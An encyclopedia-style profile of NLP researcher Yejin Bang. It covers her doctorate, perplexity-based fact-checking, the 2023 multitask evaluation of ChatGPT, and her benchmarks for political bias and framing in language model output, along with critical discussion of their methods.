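# Yejin Bang: career and research on testing language models

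## Education, research posts and collaborators

Yejin Bang is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Bang received a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 2025, and most of Bang's work is about testing whether language models' output can be trusted. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and scoring rules for comparing models. Bang later used "hallucination" to mean output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input.

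### Doctorate and training

Bang appears in university records as Ye Jin Bang. According to an HKUST calendar notice, *PHD in Electronic & Comp Engg*, Bang's doctorate is in Electronic and Computer Engineering. Pascale Fung and Daniel Perez Palomar supervised it. In the thesis, *Can I trust AI? Benchmarking Large Language Models* (2025), Bang divides trust into three dimensions and pairs each with a fault in the tests of the time.

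The first dimension is robustness, meaning reliable performance whatever users type. Older benchmarks suited models built for a single task and could not fully assess a general chatbot, so Bang contributed a diagnostic benchmark for ChatGPT. The second is alignment with human values, which covers social bias and the treatment of political, cultural and ethical perspectives. Bang argued that existing methods gave little insight into which values a model's output expresses, and contributed benchmarks that measure values both in what models do and in how they represent those values. The third is avoiding hallucination. Researchers often confused hallucination with factuality (whether a statement is correct according to an outside authority), and many of their tests were open to data leakage, in which test questions end up in training data. Bang responded with a hallucination benchmark that has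 a stricter taxonomy and generates new test questions.

There is less evidence about Bang's earlier education. A student profile from 2016–17 lists a Yejin Bang as an HKUST engineering ambassador studying for a BEng in Computer Science, class of 2019. It doesn't confirm that the degree was awarded. The link to the researcher rests on the shared name and university, though the dates also fit Bang's publication record, which begins in 2019.

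At HKUST, Bang did research at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE), which Fung directed from 2018 to 2024. In a university biography, Fung describes it as an interdisciplinary centre promoting "human-centric AI". Fung's website lists research themes including trustworthy AI, misinformation, chatbots, neglected languages, vision-language models and robots for elderly care, and Bang's publications touch on most of them. Bang also interned in Paris at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. According to Bang's homepage, the internship ended on April 25, 2025. Fung was a senior director of AI research at the same laboratory.

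### Co-authors

Yejin Bang's author page in the ACL Anthology, the paper archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists 14 papers from 2019 to 2025. Fung co-wrote all of them. Nayeon Lee co-wrote seven, Samuel Cahyawijaya, Etsuko Ishii, Ziwei Ji and Andrea Madotto five each, and Delong Chen four. Bang's collaborators changed along with the subject of the research. The seven papers with Lee start in 2019 and are mostly about misinformation, political slant and prejudice, while the five with Ji all date from 2023 or later and are mostly about hallucination.

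Bang is first author of six of the 14 papers: the 2023 evaluation of ChatGPT, four papers on politics and human values, and the hallucination benchmark HalluLens. The papers Bang led therefore closely match the subject of the thesis. The other eight have different first authors, though the 2021 fact-checking paper lists Lee and Bang as equal contributors.

A second index, whose page is also titled *Yejin Bang*, has a larger total of 31 entries between 2019 and 2026, but it counts the fact-checking paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. It also lists *The Pyramid of Captions* (2024) separately from *What Makes for Good Image Captions?* (2025), which presents a method also called Pyramid of Captions.

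### Fact-checking by perplexity

In the earliest paper in the record, *Understanding the Shades of Sexism in Popular TV Series* (2019), Lee, Bang and colleagues set out to collect sexist remarks without paying people to label every line of dialogue. They assumed that characters with sexist personas, as defined by psychological theories of sexism, are more prone to sexist comments when they talk about women, and their experiment supported this. The next project, Bang's most developed work outside the thesis, was also designed to need few human labels.

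In early 2020, rumours about COVID-19 spread before anyone had labelled enough of them to train a classifier. In *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020) proposed using a language model's probabilities to detect false claims instead. They reasoned that a false claim tends to pair its subject with words that rarely accompany it in truthful writing. In their example, a model exposed to reliable text continues "5G communication transmits" with "information" at a probability of about 0.7, and with "COVID-19" at about 0.0002.

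Perplexity turns such probabilities into one score for a whole sentence. For a claim made of $C$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_C$, scored after a passage of evidence $e$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{p(x_i\mid e,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/C}$$

For a claim of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the inverse probabilities multiply to $2 \times 50 = 100$, and the square root gives a perplexity of 10. Improbable wording raises the score. Taking the root keeps claims from scoring high merely because they are long.

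In the 2020 version, Lee and colleagues picked three evidence sentences per claim, from scientific articles for medical claims and from fact-checkers' source material for political ones. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that predates the pandemic, on all of the evidence together before scoring the claims, and did not yet place evidence in front of each claim. "5G helps COVID-19 spread" scored 178.2, and the statement that the virus spreads mainly through respiratory droplets scored 5.8. Any claim above a threshold counted as false. The thresholds for medical claims lay between 15 and 24, so some sound advice also counted as false, such as the recommendation to avoid touching eyes, nose and mouth, which scored 26.5.

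The method reached 75.4% accuracy on 142 medical claims, against 64.8% for the best rival system. It reached 74.4% on 340 political claims, behind the 80.3% of a classifier trained on about 10,000 labelled political claims. These results are less impressive than they look because most of the claims were false. A program that always answered "false" would have scored 71% on the medical claims, close to the method's accuracy, and 77% on the political claims, which is better than the method did. Lee and colleagues also called the method unsupervised, although they used labelled claims to choose the threshold.

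In the follow-up, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) were more open about the labels and made the method simpler to run by dropping the extra training. They put the evidence directly before the claim, as in the formula above, and computed perplexity over the claim's tokens alone. They then used a handful of labelled examples to find the threshold that best separates supported from unsupported claims. Because the model's weights never change, the examples are needed only to set this one number, so two can be enough to start with. The method predicts whether the evidence supports a claim, so it puts claims with insufficient evidence in the same class as claims that the evidence refutes.

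The table shows results with two labelled examples and the smallest GPT-2. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores poorly. "Majority guess" is such a classifier and gives every claim the more common label. The last column shows the best result from four other language models, which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the same two examples.

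| Test set | Accuracy, majority guess | Accuracy, perplexity | Macro-F1, majority guess | Macro-F1, perplexity | Macro-F1, best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, scientific (172 claims) | 58.7% | 66.8% | 37.0% | 64.4% | 48.5% |
| COVID-19, social (340 claims) | 77.4% | 62.6% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 44.4% |
| FEVER, altered Wikipedia sentences (6,666 claims) | 50.0% | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

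Averaged over three random draws of examples, macro-F1 is about 27, 10 and 24 points higher than with majority guessing, a large gain from two labels. But on the social claims, accuracy was almost 15 points below majority guessing, and it was still lower with 50 examples, at 73.6%. Lee and colleagues prioritized macro-F1 because their classes were uneven. This is a fair choice for comparing methods, though a newsroom sorting mostly false claims would want to see both measures.

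They also tested whether the evidence affected the results. With the largest GPT-2 and 50 examples, macro-F1 on FEVER fell from 71.7% to 47.6% when they removed the evidence. The score therefore depends on the passage placed before the claim, and not only on what GPT-2 learned in training.

The method is weakest on negation. In the 2020 paper, it failed to flag the false claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms because the best evidence was a sentence saying that nothing indicates ibuprofen does so. The two sentences share nearly all their words, and shared words lower perplexity whether the evidence supports the claim or contradicts it. For the 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues tested this directly by pairing scientific claims with negated copies ("5g does not help covid-19 spread") and reversing the labels. Accuracy with two examples fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, barely above the 50% that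 guessing would score on the balanced set this pairing produced. The fine-tuned RoBERTa model they ran for comparison scored only 46.8%.

Odd phrasing causes the opposite mistake, because a true but clumsy sentence gets a high perplexity score. Perhaps for these reasons, Lee and colleagues suggested using perplexity only to decide which claims human fact-checkers should look at first. In both COVID-19 sets, more than 80% of the top-ranked claims were unsupported at every cutoff they used. That is well above the 59% of scientific claims that were unsupported overall, but the ranking may help little with the social claims, 77% of which were unsupported anyway.

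### Chatbots, a dataset and a robot

Bang worked on chatbots alongside the fact-checking. Zhaojiang Lin led *XPersona* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which extends an English collection of conversations between characters with set personas to six more languages. Models trained on several languages at once did better than a pipeline that translates to and from English, and as well as models trained on one language. Models that had to apply what they had learned in one language to another did worse. Lin also led *The Adapter-Bot*, whose abstract is in Bang's publication list. It keeps one conversational model fixed and adds a small trainable module, called an adapter, for each skill, so developers can add weather reports or film recommendations without retraining the rest. The 2021 version had 12 response styles and six such task skills.

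Bang also worked on two projects that involved more than text. Bang is second author, after Caner Hazirbas, of the 2022 paper on the design of Casual Conversations v2, Meta's dataset for measuring algorithmic bias and robustness. The dataset uses material from people who consented to its use. In 2024 Bang co-authored work on a dialogue system for humanoid robots that interview patients. According to Bang's homepage, this work won third place for the Best Industry Application Award at RO-MAN, an IEEE conference on communication between robots and people.

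### Video papers and last documented post

Since mid-2025, Bang has co-authored three papers about video, all with Delong Chen as first author and Fung as last. The papers are about world models, which are systems that predict how an action will change a situation.

*WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the paper closest to the thesis, is a benchmark in which a model sees one picture from before an activity and one from after it, and must pick the video clip that accounts for the change. In a harder version, the model must give the right order of three to ten clips. To prevent the model from answering by matching backgrounds, the clips show the same action in a different setting or from another viewpoint. The best systems at the time scored 57.0% on the single actions and 38.1% on the sequences, while people could solve both without error.

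In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) trained a planning model to describe in words each next step and the change it causes. The model can write one plan directly, or draft several and let a second model, the critic, choose the one that should end closest to the goal. Choosing among drafts is slower, but in human comparisons it raised the system's Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise preferences, by 27%.

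The third paper, *Action100M* (Chen, Kasarla and colleagues, 2026), provides training material in the form of 147 million labelled video segments. An automatic pipeline produced them from 1.2 million instructional videos, or 14.6 years of footage. The pipeline cuts each video into nested segments, captions them and uses a language model to merge the captions into descriptions of actions.

The affiliations on these papers are the closest thing to evidence of where Bang worked after the internship. *WorldPrediction* (June 2025) lists Bang under both FAIR Paris and HKUST. The planning paper (September 2025) and *Action100M* (January 2026) list Bang under Meta FAIR only, although *Action100M* gives Chen and Fung an HKUST affiliation as well. Bang may have taken a job at Meta, but could equally have done the work as an intern, since papers usually come out after the work is done.

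Bang's homepage is the last documented statement of Bang's position, but it does not settle the question either. The copy stored in February 2026 listed Bang as a "Ph.D. Candidate" at CAiRE who was looking for full-time work, and its latest news item was from May 2025. The doctorate is dated 2025, so at least the "Ph.D. Candidate" label was out of date by February 2026.

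## The 2023 evaluation of ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022 without publishing benchmark results, and most of what people knew about its abilities in the first weeks came from anecdotes. Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) set out to measure these abilities in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*. The thirteen authors, all at CAiRE, posted the paper in February 2023 and published it that November at IJCNLP-AACL, a computational linguistics conference in Bali. It won an Area Chair Award there, according to HKUST's *Prof. Pascale FUNG's Team Won Resource Award and Area Chair Award*.

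### Design

Single-task benchmarks suited ChatGPT poorly because its users could ask for anything and then change the request. Broad collections of tests existed by 2022, but OpenAI offered no programming interface for ChatGPT, so outsiders could not easily run thousands of questions through it. Bang and colleagues instead took small samples from many public test sets.

The evaluation used 23 datasets covering eight kinds of task: summarization, translation, sentiment analysis, question answering, misinformation detection, two kinds of dialogue, and a new image-drawing test. ChatGPT answered 30 questions from most of the question-answering sets, including HotpotQA, which has 7,405 test questions. The summarization sets supplied 50 texts each, and the main translation test used 30 sentences in each of 12 languages.

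The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no solved examples. The researchers graded the reasoning answers by hand, had native speakers judge translations in six languages, and used automatic measures to score the summaries and the other translations. The paper's introduction dates the tested version of ChatGPT to 2022, but another passage gives 2019, which must be an error. In October 2023 the team ran many of the same tests on GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model.

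ChatGPT beat the best earlier zero-shot result on 9 of the 13 datasets that had one. Models fine-tuned for a single task still did better on most datasets, though ChatGPT beat them on four. Two of the tests reused the COVID-19 claims from Bang's fact-checking work with Lee. ChatGPT judged 46 of 50 scientific claims correctly, but Bang and colleagues pointed out that its training data, unlike that of the earlier models, covered the pandemic. On the social claims, they reported 73.3% accuracy (22 of 30) after leaving out 20 claims that ChatGPT declined to judge. With those included, it judged only 44% correctly.

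### Reasoning

Bang and colleagues sorted the reasoning questions into ten categories, choosing test sets that mainly need one kind of reasoning each.

| Category | What the questions ask for | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | What must follow from stated facts | 75/90 | 73/90 |
| Inductive | A general pattern drawn from particular cases | 33/90 | 53/90 |
| Abductive | The likeliest explanation of an event | 26/30 | 25/30 |
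| Mathematical | The solution to a maths problem | 13/30 | 21/30 |
| Temporal | How long events last and how they relate in time | 26/30 | 30/30 |
| Spatial | Where one object lies relative to another | 87/184 | 39/60 |
| Commonsense | Everyday knowledge | 80/90 | 82/90 |
| Causal | The right cause or effect | 24/30 | 25/30 |
| Multi-hop | An answer that combines several pieces of information | 8/30 | 12/30 |
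| Analogical | The next step in a pattern of letters | 30/30 | not reported |

ChatGPT answered 402 of 634 questions correctly, or 63.41%. (The February version of the paper had 64.33%.) Based on this average, Bang and colleagues called ChatGPT "an unreliable reasoner".

The average is not a very good summary. It pools all the answers, so spatial questions make up 29% of it, partly because the team added 60 of them to find out why ChatGPT was doing badly. Weighting each category equally would give about 68%. The average also includes two sets of questions twice, once in their original wording and once in an improved one. The mathematics score is 13 out of 30 in the results table but 7 out of 30 in the text. Even a score of 68% would mean that ChatGPT got almost a third of the questions wrong. But the category scores run from 27% to 100%, so a user with a particular task in mind learns little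 from the average.

The paper focused most on the gap between deduction and induction. One deductive item includes the facts that sheep are afraid of mice and that Winona is a sheep, and asks what Winona is afraid of. ChatGPT correctly answered "mice". One inductive item includes the facts that Bernhard and Brian are swans and that Brian is yellow, and asks what colour Bernhard is. The expected answer is yellow, but ChatGPT replied that the information did not specify his colour. With the original wording, ChatGPT got 19 of 30 deductive items right and none of the 30 inductive ones. When the prompt explicitly asked for a reasonable inference, the scores rose to 28 and 20.

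Bang and colleagues described ChatGPT as a "lazy reasoner" that struggles more with induction. Its score of zero is weak evidence for this, because one swan being yellow is little reason to think another is, and "not specified" is a defensible reply. GPT-4 also scored 0 out of 30 with the original wording but 25 with the new one, so the original items seem to test whether a model interprets the question as a request for a guess. The new wording may also have helped because the printed example of the inductive prompt has an extra line stating that the most recent fact is the correct one.

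ChatGPT also did better at deduction than induction on a second pair of test sets, scoring 28 of 30 and 13 of 30. The inductive set, CLUTRR, uses short stories about families. In one, Jason takes his grandson Donald fishing, and Donald has a brother called Russell. ChatGPT answered that Russell was Jason's brother, which is plainly wrong, so this is better evidence of a weakness. It's less clear that the weakness is in induction, since anyone who knows the words for family relationships can deduce the answer. The deductive set asks about school science, and Bang and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT may have drawn on information from its training. GPT-4 scored 28 of 30 on CLUTRR a few months later.

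Samples of 30 are also too small to rank causal reasoning (24) against abductive or temporal reasoning (26 each), since a score of 24 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%. The tests do show that multi-hop reasoning was worse than all three, because its score of 8 out of 30 has an interval of about 14% to 44%.

Data leakage may have raised ChatGPT's scores. The test sets were public, and for two of the three commonsense sets the team used questions whose answers were also public. ChatGPT may have been trained on some of this material, which makes its high scores more doubtful than its low ones. Bang and colleagues also noted that OpenAI was still tuning ChatGPT, so anyone who repeated the tests a few months later could have been testing a different model under the same name.

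These objections weaken the ranking of abilities more than they weaken the description "unreliable". On deductive items, where the facts determine the answer, a change of wording raised the score from 19 to 28. Someone who didn't know the better wording would have had no warning of the difference. In *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) also found inconsistency, and judged that better prompts and larger models were each unlikely to eliminate it.

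Bang and colleagues asked ChatGPT 60 extra spatial questions, 20 for each of three ways of describing a position. ChatGPT got 17 right when the text used plain words such as "under", 11 when the direction was diagonal, and only 5 when the text used clock positions, as in "G is at Y's 6 o'clock". Although the samples were small, this breakdown is much more useful to a developer than the overall spatial score of 47%.

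### Languages

Native speakers checked 30 translations in each direction between English and six other languages. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was the main source of training text for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. A language's share of the archive therefore gives a rough idea of how much text in that language ChatGPT was trained on.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Correct into English | Correct from English |
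|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.8% | 24/30 | 14/30 |
| French | 4.6% | 29/30 | 25/30 |
| Indonesian | 0.8% | 28/30 | 19/30 |
| Korean | 0.7% | 22/30 | 12/30 |
| Javanese | 0.002% | 7/30 | 6/30 |
| Sundanese | 0.001% | 9/30 | 0/30 |

From the Chinese and Korean results, Bang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT understood non-Latin scripts better than it could write them. A likely reason is that a model translating from Chinese only has to recover the meaning, and can then write in English, which makes up 46% of Common Crawl. To translate into Chinese, it has to choose the right characters, having learned from far less text. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese has about six times Indonesian's share of Common Crawl, yet ChatGPT translated Chinese worse in both directions. The evidence about scripts is also weak, because ChatGPT translated ten fewer sentences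 correctly into Chinese than from it, ten fewer for Korean, and nine fewer for Indonesian, which uses the Latin script.

ChatGPT could also classify sentiment in a language it failed to identify. It classified the sentiment of Javanese sentences with 78% accuracy, close to its 84% for English, but identified none of them as Javanese and mostly labeled them Indonesian. For Buginese, a regional language of Indonesia, its sentiment accuracy was 56%. The newer GPT-4 identified Buginese 64% of the time, compared with 12% for ChatGPT, but its sentiment accuracy for the language was only 10%.

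### Drawing through code

ChatGPT handled only text at the time, so Bang and colleagues tested its understanding of images by having it write SVG, a code format that describes pictures as shapes with positions and colours. For each of 50 countries, ChatGPT described the national flag in words, then wrote code to draw it. The researchers displayed the result and counted missing parts and errors in layout, colour, and shape or size. They then asked for up to two revisions, naming one type of error each time.

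Only 2 of ChatGPT's 50 first drawings of flags were free of errors, and 12 were after two revisions. Between 6% and 8% of flags got worse at each revision. Without the written description, 62% of flags had four or more errors, rather than 32%. Shapes were the most common problem. ChatGPT gave the Canadian flag the right layout and colours but could not draw the maple leaf, and its own description, "a red maple leaf in the center", did not include any details of the leaf's shape.

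### Hallucination

The evidence on hallucination is mostly examples. The main count comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where ChatGPT failed to answer 35% of 65 questions truthfully. For the other tasks, Bang and colleagues described what they saw in the output without giving a rate.

Nearly all of ChatGPT's hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning that the source text neither supported nor contradicted them. In a Korean translation of a sentence about diabetes, ChatGPT added a mention of electrical nerve stimulation. In a news summary, it expanded "Britain and five other countries" into a list of the six countries. The list was correct but still counted as an extrinsic hallucination, because the names were not in the article. Cases that contradicted the input were rare. In one, ChatGPT described the Mexican flag as having vertical bands and then drew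 it with horizontal ones.

The two categories were hard to distinguish in practice. In one answer, ChatGPT called a man's daughter his wife's "stepdaughter", though the question included no step-relations. The paper labelled this answer intrinsic in its table of examples but discussed it as extrinsic in the main text.

### Follow-up prompts

Bang and colleagues also measured whether a second request improved the first answer. For summarization, they had ChatGPT summarize 50 chat conversations and then sent the prompt "Please make the summary shorter". The ROUGE-1 score rose by 7.99 points, which the abstract gives as 8%. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with one written by a person. In its usual form, it combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's words that are in the human summary) and recall $R$ (the share of the human summary's words that are in the model's):

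$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the human summary has 10 words. A 40-word summary that contains 8 of them has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8, for a score of 0.32. Cutting it to 15 words with 7 matches raises the score to 0.56, even with one fewer match. ChatGPT's first summaries were often too long, sometimes longer than the conversation, so much of the gain probably came just from being shorter. Users may well prefer the shorter version, but a higher ROUGE-1 score doesn't show that it is more accurate.

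For translation, the researchers used the follow-up prompt to ask ChatGPT to edit its output so that the meaning matched the original. The abstract reports a gain of 2% in ChrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation. The detailed results include no ChrF++ scores for this experiment. In a test on 50 English sentences translated into Marathi, editing made the Marathi slightly worse on all three measures used, but when Google Translate turned the Marathi back into English, the edited versions were closer to the original. Native speakers who checked the six-language set found more correct translations after editing.

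ChatGPT used earlier turns inconsistently in dialogue too, a fault that a test with one question at a time could not have revealed. In one exchange, a user asked for restaurants rated 3 or higher and later for Italian food, and ChatGPT suggested a pizzeria rated 2. It corrected itself when the user repeated the condition.

### Other evaluations and later models

Lai, Ngo and colleagues also tested ChatGPT that year, in *ChatGPT Beyond English*. They covered more languages than Bang and colleagues, 37 in total, across seven tasks, and found that ChatGPT did worse than earlier models. This is compatible with the results of Bang and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT beat most earlier zero-shot results but that models trained for a single task did better than ChatGPT on most datasets.

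Evaluations of ChatGPT's reasoning differed. *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future* (2023) compares Bang and colleagues' results with those of another evaluation, which rated ChatGPT average at commonsense reasoning and good at arithmetic. Bang and colleagues found it strong at commonsense reasoning (80 out of 90) and weak in mathematics. Mathematical and commonsense reasoning are broad categories, and a model's score in either depends on the test set used.

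All these scores are now out of date, and newer tests set much harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on 22 of 29 tasks in *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models reproduce and extend research in the same field.

Bang and colleagues' decision to test many abilities and report each one separately has held up much better than the scores. Strong models can still be uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2 out of 6 and 2 out of 5 on two of the other *PHYRD* tasks, which an average would hide. Researchers have also taken multi-turn testing much further. *MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) has 3,600 problems across 40 tasks that a model can solve only over several turns. It scores them automatically, whereas the 2023 samples were small because they had to be checked by hand.

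## Measuring political bias and human values in model output

For most of the ChatGPT evaluation, Bang and colleagues could compare the model's answers with correct ones. Questions about abortion or immigration have no agreed answer, so Bang and various co-authors looked for other ways to assess the responses. Bang's thesis places this work under alignment with human values.

### Chatbots and slanted news

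In 2021, developers usually had chatbots avoid politics by changing the subject. Bang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots*, wanted chatbots to discuss politics without taking sides or giving offence, an ability they called political prudence. They filled templates with politicians' names, contested topics and political beliefs to make 458 neutral prompts and 545 slanted ones, then tested six chatbots on them. They used two classifiers to count replies that were offensive or hyper-partisan in style. For slanted prompts, they used a third model to count replies that agreed or disagreed with the user, since either response reveals a side.

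Chatbots that were rarely offensive could still be hyper-partisan. For example, 5% of the chatbot PersonaChat's replies to neutral prompts were offensive, but 74% were hyper-partisan. Bang and colleagues got the best scores by altering the chatbot Blenderbot to answer political prompts with text from Wikipedia. Only 15% of the altered version's replies to neutral prompts were hyper-partisan, compared with 46% for the ordinary Blenderbot.

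These rates are rough because the partisanship classifier was trained on news articles and may have misclassified chatty language as partisan. A chatbot can also score well while giving unhelpful replies. For example, when prompted with the claim that Alaska voters would vote for Trump, the Wikipedia version replied with the date of the 2016 election.

The website AllSides pairs left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of the same event with a neutral summary by an expert. For *NeuS* (2022), Lee, Bang and colleagues collected 3,564 of these sets and trained BART, a text-generating model, to write the neutral summary from the three reports. They also devised a score for framing bias, the slant that comes from a text's choice of facts and wording. To calculate it, they remove every word that also appears in the expert's summary, keep the remaining words with clearly positive or negative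 associations, and add up how emotionally arousing those words are according to a published word list.

The source articles averaged 10.40 on this score, and the best model's summaries averaged 2.53. Some of that drop comes from summarizing itself, because a shorter text has fewer words to add up. But the score also matched human judgments 80% of the time on which of two summaries was more biased. Lee and colleagues also noticed that a headline is a good indicator of its article's slant, and that summarizers can hallucinate political content. One summarizer invented tweets in which Trump attacked the "fake news media".

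Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, changed how the summarizer learns. A loss is a measure of error that training reduces, and they added a second term to the usual one:

$$L = L_{\text{summary}} + \lambda L_{\text{polar}}$$

The new term, $L_{\text{polar}}$, falls as the model gets better at producing the right-leaning article from the left-leaning one and vice versa, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training in both directions was meant to teach the model what the two sides have in common. The best version lowered the bias score from 2.53 to 1.78, while training in one direction lowered it only to 2.33 or 2.47. Human judges found its summaries less biased than the earlier model's in 53% of comparisons and equally biased in 23%.

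The bias score counts only words that are present, so it can't detect what a headline leaves out. In one printed example, the left-leaning and centrist headlines about Trump's visit to a church both mentioned tear gas, and the expert's headline mentioned the dispersal of protesters. The best model generated "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests", which avoided the right-leaning headline's word "riots" but also left out the treatment of the protesters.

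### Political stance in headlines

By 2024, researchers were commonly testing LLMs for political bias with questionnaires designed for people, such as the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead measured bias in what models write. Because of the earlier finding about headlines, the team had eleven open models write 1,000 headlines on each of 14 subjects. Ten were political topics, such as gun control and immigration, and four were events, such as the war in Ukraine. For the events, the team analysed only framing, to avoid defining the opposing stances themselves.

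The basic prompt asked for ten news headlines on a topic without mentioning a side. The team then asked for ten headlines favoring each side, for example "Write 10 Pro same-sex marriage news headlines". They used these two sets as reference points for the headlines from the basic prompt.

To compare headlines, Bang and colleagues used sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and sentences with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up, with 1 meaning the same direction. For each ordinary headline $\hat{y}_k$, the method finds its nearest neighbour (the most similar headline) in the supporting set and in the opposing set. It then averages these best similarities over all $n$ headlines:

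$$d_{\text{pro}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}\left(\hat{y}_k,\,y_{\text{pro}}^{\text{NN-}k}\right),\qquad d_{\text{opp}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}\left(\hat{y}_k,\,y_{\text{opp}}^{\text{NN-}k}\right)$$

The minus sign turns similarity into distance, so the lower value marks the closer side. The strength of the stance is $|d_{\text{pro}}-d_{\text{opp}}|$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a headline has similarities of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.72 to three supporting headlines. Only the highest, 0.72, counts. If the best matches average 0.70 for the supporting set and 0.47 for the opposing set, then $d_{\text{pro}}=-0.70$ and $d_{\text{opp}}=-0.47$. The difference is 0.23, or 23%, toward support. This 23% is a gap in average similarity, not the share of headlines that were supportive.

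A model counts as neutral on a topic if the two sets of similarities don't differ significantly at the 0.01 level, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance more than 1% of the time. With 1,000 headlines, this standard is hard to meet. If the gaps for individual headlines had a standard deviation of 0.15, for instance, an average gap of just over 0.01 would be enough for the method to assign the model a side.

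Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic came out neutral. Some of the individual scores were:

| Model | Topic | Closer side | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 13B | Same-sex marriage | Support | 23% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | Immigration | Opposition | 14% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | Reproductive rights | Support | 7.4% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | Death penalty | Opposition | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | Same-sex marriage | Support | 3.3% |
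| Falcon-instruct 40B | Same-sex marriage | Support | 19% |

The models leaned liberal overall, particularly on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform. But a single left–right score would have hidden much of the variation between models and topics. Falcon-instruct 40B leaned conservative on immigration and reproductive rights. On reproductive rights, five models leaned towards support, five leaned towards opposition and one was neutral, with an average strength of only 3.07%.

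### Framing

Two models can show the same political stance but produce very different headlines, so the second stage compares what the headlines are about and how they are worded. Bang and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 model to sort headlines into 15 general frames, such as economics, morality and public opinion. They used other programs to identify named entities (people, places and organizations) and classify each headline as positive, negative or neutral about them. Because there is no ideal set of frames to use as a reference, they compared the models with each other.

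Models whose headlines opposed the death penalty often mentioned Pope Francis and the families of murder victims. On same-sex marriage, Llama-2-chat 7B mentioned the Supreme Court almost twice as often as the average model. Unlike a position on a political compass, these details show readers where a score comes from.

The headlines also focused on the United States, even for topics that apply to any country. On immigration, most models mentioned the US more than any other entity. English prompts probably contributed to this, although the Arabic–English model Jais featured the United Arab Emirates in 64% of the subjects. Yi, a Chinese model, mostly did not focus on China.

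Larger models were not reliably more neutral. Yi-chat 6B was neutral on four of the ten topics and had the weakest average stance of any model, 4.77%. A separate classifier flagged biased wording in 1.9% of Yi-chat 6B's headlines and 3.8% of the larger Yi-chat 34B's. The two Llama models took different stances on three topics, even though they belong to the same family. There were too few pairs of models to show how size affects neutrality in general.

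### Weaknesses of the headline method

The biggest problem with comparing models is that each one is measured against reference headlines it wrote itself. If a model writes mild headlines when asked to oppose something, its ordinary headlines will resemble them and seem closer to the opposing side. Bang and colleagues chose this design to capture each model's own understanding of a topic, and they acknowledged that the two reference sets might not be equally extreme. The gap between the two Llama models (23% and 3.3%) could therefore partly reflect different reference headlines. Also scoring every model against one shared set would show how much this matters.

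The method can also count accuracy as bias, because it treats being equally distant from two sides as neutral. For climate change, the reference prompts asked for headlines by a "climate change advocate" and a "climate change denier". An accurate headline about rising temperatures will resemble the first set more, and the method will count that as bias. A similar problem arises with headlines about same-sex marriage. Bang and colleagues linked the 13B Llama model's stronger support to its frequent references to legalization, which appeared in 32% of its related headlines, against 15% for the 7B model. One of their examples, "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States", is a statement of fact. Mentioning legalization so often may be a form of slant, but the stance score can't distinguish that from accuracy.

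The results may not carry over to other kinds of writing. Headlines are short and tend to exaggerate, whereas a chatbot asked about abortion can set out several views. Bang and colleagues limited their findings to headlines, though they expected the method to work for other tasks. The tested models were also early ones, such as Llama 2, so the scores are a poor guide to the models people use now.

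### Sensitivity to the question

Other researchers were finding that the way a test asks its questions can change the result. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models answered the Political Compass Test differently when they did not have to pick one of its options. Paraphrasing the questions also changed the answers.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) measured this instability on a larger scale in *Only a Little to the Left*. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Each statement had three versions, including one that expressed the opposite view, and ten different introductions. Eleven models produced 88,110 responses. A model that agreed with both a statement and its opposite did not count as biased.

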